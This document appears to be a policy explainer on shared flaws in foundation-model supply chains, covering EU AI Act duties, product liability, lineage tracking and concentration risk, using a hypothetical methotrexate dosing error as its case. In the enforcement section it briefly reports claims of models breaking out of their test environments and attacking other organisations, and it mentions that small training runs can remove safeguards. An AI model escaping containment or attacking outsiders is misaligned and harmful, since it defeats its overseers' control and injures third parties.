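Z.ai has also fallen behind. It planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but one source said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The same source blamed part of the existing delay on American companies' efforts to stop distillation.

Suppose a new open-weight model is four months behind the best closed one at release. If the next open-weight model arrives six months later, the first will be about ten months behind by then, or 16 months behind if the next takes a year. Smaller updates would narrow the gap. In late November, for example, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights.

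The delays could be shorter. DeepSeek is training its next main model, V5, on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that works, Chinese developers will depend less on American chips. But an analyst quoted by VOA expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the short term.

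The rule doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. A Western firm that has fine-tuned Kimi K3 can keep using it, but may have to wait longer for a better version or choose another model family.

### Moving to another model

Replacing a model is much easier when the firm has kept its data and tests separate from it:

| What the firm has | What happens when it changes its base model |
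|---|---|
| Labelled test examples | It can reuse them unchanged |
| Prompts | It can reuse the text, but has to test it and may have to reword it |
| Documents for retrieval | It can reuse them, and has to process them again only if the embedding model changes |
| Training examples | It can usually reuse them, subject to any limits on text from closed models |
| Adapters and fine-tuned weights | It has to train again |

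A LoRA adapter won't fit a new model whose matrices are a different size. Even if it fits, it is unlikely to help, because it was trained to adjust the old model's weights.

When a firm fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the model's owner normally keeps the fine-tuned weights, so the firm loses access to its fine-tuned model when the owner retires the base model.

For a small model, the computing for a new fine-tuning run costs far less than paying an engineer for a week to check the new model's answers.

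A small test set can also fail to show that a new model is worse. If the new model correctly sorts 90% of 500 test complaints, its true accuracy could easily be 2.6 percentage points higher or lower, so the firm might not notice that it misfiles one more complaint in every hundred than the old one. The firm can compare the models more reliably by giving both the same complaints and examining those they sort differently.

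### What financial authorities are worried about

Banks and insurers have to plan for a supplier's failure, and many of them rely on the same few suppliers. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey published in November 2024, outside suppliers provided about a third of the AI uses that financial firms reported. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions of model suppliers, up from 18% in 2022.

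In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that disruption at one of a few AI suppliers could threaten the whole financial system, especially if firms couldn't quickly switch to another. It added that firms using similar models might take similar positions in the markets and react in the same way during a crisis. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a report that examined dependence on generative AI suppliers. It found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked much of the data they needed.

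None of this is evidence that an AI supplier's failure has caused a financial crisis, but a backup plan that works for one bank may not work if every bank uses it at once. Suppose two suppliers each handle 40% of banks' requests, and their customers all name the other supplier as their backup. If one supplier fails, the other's workload doubles, and it is unlikely to have enough spare chips. A bank that can run a smaller open-weight model on its own computers could at least keep its most urgent work going.

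## Who is responsible for shared flaws, and what would reduce the risk?

When a flaw in a base model harms someone in the European Union, the firm that made the finished product will usually be held responsible. The base model's developer has to document the model and, if it is very large, test it for serious risks. Firms in between that adapt the model often have few or no duties under the EU's AI Act. Repairing the base model and recording what people have built on it would most reduce the risk from known flaws. Using several suppliers limits the spread of unknown flaws, but only partly, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

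### A wrong dose at a clinic

Suppose a developer trains a base model on web pages that repeat an error about methotrexate, a drug that people with arthritis take once a week. Taking it every day can be fatal. A second firm trains the model further on medical text and sells the result. A third fine-tunes that version to answer patients' questions, and a clinic puts the chatbot on its website. About once per 1,000 questions about the drug, the chatbot tells a patient to take the weekly dose daily. One patient follows this advice and ends up in hospital.

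| | Could it have found the error? | Could it have repaired it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's developer | It had the training data, but no special reason to check this drug | It could retrain the model, but not replace copies that others had downloaded |
| Medical-model firm | It could test drug questions, but probably couldn't see the original data | It could train on correct answers and send its customers a new version |
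| Chatbot firm | It could test the finished product | It could fine-tune again, or block all answers about doses |
| Clinic | It might hear from a patient | It could switch the chatbot off |

The chatbot firm has the best chance of catching the error before a patient sees it, but that chance is still poor. If an average of one in 1,000 answers about methotrexate is wrong, the firm could test 300 questions and still have a 74% chance of missing the error (0.999³⁰⁰). Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,000 questions on this one drug.

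### What the AI Act requires of a model's developer

The AI Act's "general-purpose AI model" is roughly what this reference calls a foundation model. The company that develops one and puts it on the European market under its own name is the model's provider, wherever the company is based. A model normally counts as general-purpose under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with 1 billion weights on a large dataset typically takes about that much computing.

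A provider must give downstream developers documents about the model, even if they don't ask. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the contents: the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical design, instructions for building it into a product, and the type, origin and selection of its training data. The provider must also follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and keep a fuller technical file for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

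These documents would help the chatbot firm only indirectly, because the developer can't list an error it doesn't know about. But if the documents showed that most of the medical text came from unchecked web pages, the firm would have a reason to test the chatbot's answers to drug questions more thoroughly.

Stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU market as a whole. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

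Suppose the clinic's base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about as many as Llama 3 70B. That is below the threshold, so its developer has only the basic duties.

A developer that releases such a model under a free and open-source licence has even fewer obligations. It doesn't have to keep the technical file, write the documents for downstream developers or appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, it has to publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute them without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very large users to get separate permission. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

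The Commission reasons that open models are already transparent, which is only partly true in the clinic's case. The chatbot firm can test open weights as much as it likes, but it can't learn from them where the medical text came from.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when a firm that changes someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines fill the gap with a rule of thumb. A modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if

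operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original

If training the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. Full fine-tuning takes about as many operations per token as pretraining, so to reach the threshold the modifier would need about a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is nearly 5 trillion tokens, more than 180 times as many as in the mixture that researchers used to adapt models to African languages.

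Suppose the medical-model firm trains on 10 billion tokens, using about 4 × 10²¹ operations, and the chatbot firm trains on 15 million, using about 6 × 10¹⁸. Their combined total is about 0.2% of the threshold. The chatbot firm still has duties as the maker of an AI system. The medical-model firm sells only a model and doesn't count as that model's provider, so it has almost no duties under the Act for now, even though its changes matter to patients.

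The Commission deliberately set the threshold high. It wants to regulate modifications that change a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, and it expects few to qualify today. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more computing on a larger model.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to some of the changes that matter, though. Training on a few thousand bad examples can make a model misbehave far outside the task they cover, and people have removed safeguards with very small training runs. The European Commission calls its computing threshold only "indicative", so it could in principle treat a firm that strips out a powerful model's safeguards as a provider. But it also presents the rule to developers as assurance that most fine-tuning won't make them providers.

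The threshold can be lower if the original developer doesn't disclose how much computing it used. If the modifier can't estimate the amount either, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For the clinic's base model, this would cut the limit from 2 × 10²⁴ operations to 3.3 × 10²², or about 80 billion tokens. A national language project could reach that, as the SEA-LION team trained one of its models on 150 billion tokens.

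A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the stricter duties. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The 2026 amendments and the first enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change model providers' duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Systems for purposes such as hiring and education now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those in regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. If the clinic's chatbot counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, the later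 date applies.

A product already on sale by then can stay on sale until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities, which could include a public hospital's chatbot, must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The amendments also introduced fines for breaking two rules about supply chains. One requires a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and technical access it will give the system's maker. This would give the medical-model firm a duty towards the chatbot firm. But the rule takes effect with the other high-risk rules, so a medical chatbot's maker can't rely on it before August 2028.

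Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Another covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites unnamed sources who told Bloomberg that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January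 over models that broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. The Commission replied that it had so far only requested information.

The chatbot firm can use this system too, because under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) a downstream developer's complaint can lead to formal proceedings against a model's provider. The European Commission can demand access to the weights, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before proceedings start.

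Two authorities would share the clinic's case. The AI Office supervises the base model, and a national authority supervises the chatbot because a different company made it. To find out how the error got into the model, the national authority would have to ask the AI Office to investigate.

### Who compensates the patient

The AI Act provides for fines, which do not compensate the patient. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems and cloud services. Liability is strict, so the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The chatbot firm can therefore be liable even if its tests were as thorough as anyone could reasonably expect.

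The patient might have other targets:

- The clinic mainly provides a service, which the directive doesn't cover. But if it put its own name on the chatbot, a court might treat it as the manufacturer. It could also be liable under national medical law.
- The medical-model firm might count as a manufacturer, because the directive gives that status to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market. The Commission's one-third rule doesn't settle this, since it applies only to the AI Act.
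- The base model's developer might be liable as the maker of a defective component. If it released the model for free outside any commercial activity, it is exempt, and a firm that built the model into a commercial product can still be liable.

Nobody knows yet how courts will apply these categories to a chain of adapted models.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. This helps the patient against the chatbot firm, but the firm can't disclose training data it never had. To get that data, the patient would probably have to bring the base model's developer into the case.

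A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. The chatbot firm therefore has a strong reason to watch for corrected versions of its base model and install them.

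The new directive has gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, so the clinic would have to recover its own losses through its contracts. Products already on the market by 9 December stay under the old 1985 directive, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two systems will run side by side for about ten years. Each country also has to pass its own law. Germany was well advanced by late October and Spain was at an early stage, while Ireland had published no draft by 4 December.

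A second proposed EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on fault, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about renewed calls for such a law and the problem of assigning responsibility along a chain of developers. The Parliament is split on the issue, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

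Italy has acted alone on liability for AI harm. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* reports that since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system there have been able to get evidence disclosed, benefit from a presumption that the system caused the harm, and claim directly from the insurer. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed strict liability for software and AI, but it doesn't expect to finish its report until late 2027.

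### US state laws and voluntary commitments

American rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concentrate on the largest developers. SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times as many as the clinic's base model took. These companies must publish information about their models' safety and report critical incidents to the state. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but a single wrong dose falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

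Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, placed duties on both the developers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them, including in health care. But it dealt with discrimination, not wrong advice, and legislators later postponed it.

The commitments that leading companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A good auditor might catch a flaw in a model before anyone builds on it. But firms that adapt these companies' models and developers outside the group have made no such commitments. An injured American patient would probably have to rely on ordinary state negligence and product liability law.

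### Repairs and records of descent

The obvious place to repair the methotrexate error is the base model. Some evidence supports this, since reducing bias in a base model has also reduced it in models adapted from that base. The developer pays for the repair, but downstream firms share the cost of getting it to patients. The medical-model firm has to retrain from the corrected weights, and the chatbot firm then has to retrain from the new medical model. If testing a new version takes an engineer two weeks, 1,000 downstream firms would spend nearly $6 million in total.

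Those firms also have to know they are affected. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model theirs was derived from but doesn't require it. A complete record of these links would let a developer warn the makers of every model descended from its own. IBM, for example, could send one notice to the makers of the 146 models descended from Granite 3.1.

Shang and colleagues developed a way to check such records. Suppose someone claims that model C is a fine-tuned version of model P. The checker subtracts C's weights from P's and adds the difference to the weights P had before training to produce a third model. It gives all three models the same test inputs and turns their responses into lists of numbers. If C came from P, the lists for C and the third model should add up to the list for P, because together they hold what C kept of P's knowledge and what fine-tuning changed.

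Shang and colleagues report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models. But the checker needs a suspected parent to test and the weights of both models, so the owner of a closed model would have to give its weights to a trusted authority. For routine use, a compulsory parent tag and a file hash would take much less effort. Either would put a small burden on uploaders and a larger one on the websites that host models. These records would help identify who should look for a flaw, but they can't show whether it survived adaptation.

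### Failures that no single firm can see

Suppose 50 firms sell clinic chatbots built on the same model. In a year, patients ask each chatbot 300 questions about methotrexate, and about 15 of the 15,000 answers are wrong. Roughly three-quarters of the firms see no wrong answers, and only about two firms see more than one. A firm that sees one could reasonably dismiss it as a fluke, but anyone who saw all 15 would suspect a common cause.

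Sharing incident reports would reveal flaws common to several products. The AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and makers of high-risk systems will have to do so later. But they report to authorities, so another chatbot firm may never hear about the incidents. The case for wider sharing rests more on this reasoning than on direct evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face is one encouraging example. OpenAI identified its own models within days of Hugging Face's public account.

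However, firms have reasons not to report flaws. A report can damage a small company's reputation, and under the new liability rules a patient's lawyer might use it as evidence. A scheme that removed firms' names before passing reports on would reduce these risks, but each report would still need to identify the base model.

A regulator could also look for shared failures before anyone gets hurt by putting the same questions to every chatbot on the market. If 12 out of 20 chatbots gave the same wrong dose, their makers could check whether those chatbots were built from the same model. The earlier comparison of competing commercial services is good evidence that such tests find problems that separate audits miss. Nobody has yet shown that the tests reduce harm, which depends on what the regulator and the firms do with the results.

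Whoever runs the test would bear most of the burden, and querying 20 chatbots costs little compared with writing good medical questions. Small firms would only need to provide access. The questions would have to change regularly, or firms might train on them.

### Second suppliers, randomness and public models

A second supplier protects well against outages but less well against errors. Suppose the chatbot firm has a second company's model check every answer about doses. Each model gets 5% of these questions wrong, and the second gets half of the first model's errors wrong too. If both give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the average for models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they share a wrong answer on 1.5% of questions (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6). The check then catches 70% of the first model's errors. If errors were independent and each question had three equally likely wrong answers,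 it would catch more than 98%.

A firm that uses two models has to pay for both and resolve their disagreements, which is a burden for a small business. It also needs to know that the two models aren't derived from the same base model. Two vendors might both have built on Qwen, and a customer can't easily tell without records of what each model was built on.

Randomness can help people whom every system would otherwise reject. Suppose three employers use the same model, which wrongly rejects 200 good applicants in 1,000. If each employer interviews a random 10% of the rejected applicants, each of the 200 has a 27% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.9³). The number who get no interview falls from 200 to about 146, but the employers also interview some unsuitable people.

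Employers could instead train separate models on the same data with different random settings. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the learning method is "replicable", the chance that all the models fail a given person shrinks exponentially with the number of models, provided that a single model would usually judge that person correctly. A replicable method usually produces the same model from different samples if the random settings stay fixed.

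Randomness cannot supply missing data, such as the rare foreign qualification that a training set of 1,000 people had a 37% chance of leaving out. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 2,300. Cohen and colleagues proved that some learning problems need this kind of increase in training data whatever method the employers use.

Randomised decisions make sense for sharing out scarce opportunities such as jobs, but they don't help the clinic, where every patient needs the correct dose.

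Governments could also fund their own base models, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. This adds a supplier that a foreign company or government can't cut off. If the training data are public too, researchers can search for the pages behind an error like the one about methotrexate. Taxpayers would pay about $13 million for the final training run of a model like Llama 3 70B, plus the cost of the experiments before it, and small builders would benefit. But a public model trained on the same web pages as other models may repeat the same error, so public funding reduces dependence on a supplier more reliably than it reduces shared mistakes.

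### Easier supervision or smaller failures

Supervising three base models is easier than supervising 300. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek wrote that market concentration might also improve safety, because companies in a close race may release products too soon and spend too little on safety research. They also warned that a failure in a widely used model could spread through the economy, and that a dominant company might gain too much influence over its regulators.

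Suppose 10,000 products share one base model, which has a 10% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. An average of 1,000 products are affected per year, but in practice nothing happens in about nine years out of ten, and all 10,000 products fail together in the other. If the products were split evenly among ten independent models with the same risk, the average would still be 1,000. At least one model would have a flaw in 65% of years, but it would be almost impossible for all ten to fail at once.

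Now suppose that inspectors can concentrate on a single model and so reduce its risk to 4%. The average falls to 400 products, well below the figure for ten poorly supervised models, but the worst case is still 10,000.

Whether one model or ten is better depends on the harm. If a chatbot misfiles complaints, the total number of errors matters most, and one well-inspected model may be better. If hospitals would need to replace their chatbots all at once, 10,000 simultaneous failures could be much worse than ten separate failures of 1,000. In practice, ten models would share some flaws, so the benefit of variety is smaller than in the example. Inspectors may also achieve less than a reduction from 10% to 4%, and there is no good evidence on how much they achieve.

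Strong supervision of a single model creates its own risk. If the Commission used its emergency power to keep a flawed base model off the market, it might also cut off products that the flaw doesn't affect. Customers of Claude Fable 5 went through something similar in June 2026. The power is safer to use when downstream firms have a tested alternative to the model.

The cost of new duties depends on who has to carry them out. If a test costs $1 million and the base model's developer runs it once for 10,000 products, it costs $100 per product. If every downstream firm has to run its own test at a cost of $10,000, the total is $100 million. A large software company could easily pay $10,000, but a team that spent $200 on fine-tuning might give up. Fewer small builders would mean less choice for customers, and perhaps no product for a minor language or a rare disease.

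The EU has tried to limit this effect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes simpler documentation, lighter quality-management rules and lower penalties for small and medium-sized firms, though most of the underlying requirements stay the same. The liability directive has the opposite effect, because the smallest company in the chain may be the easiest for the patient to sue. That company could try to recover the damages from its suppliers, but it will rarely be able to negotiate terms with the developer of a leading base model.

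Some duties have to stay with the firm that builds on a base model. The model's developer can check the training data and warn its customers, but it can't foresee every use. Only the chatbot firm knows that patients will ask about methotrexate, so it has to test those questions, watch for complaints and be able to quickly block answers about doses. A small firm can manage these tasks, but it can't manage to trace an error through trillions of training tokens it has never seen.
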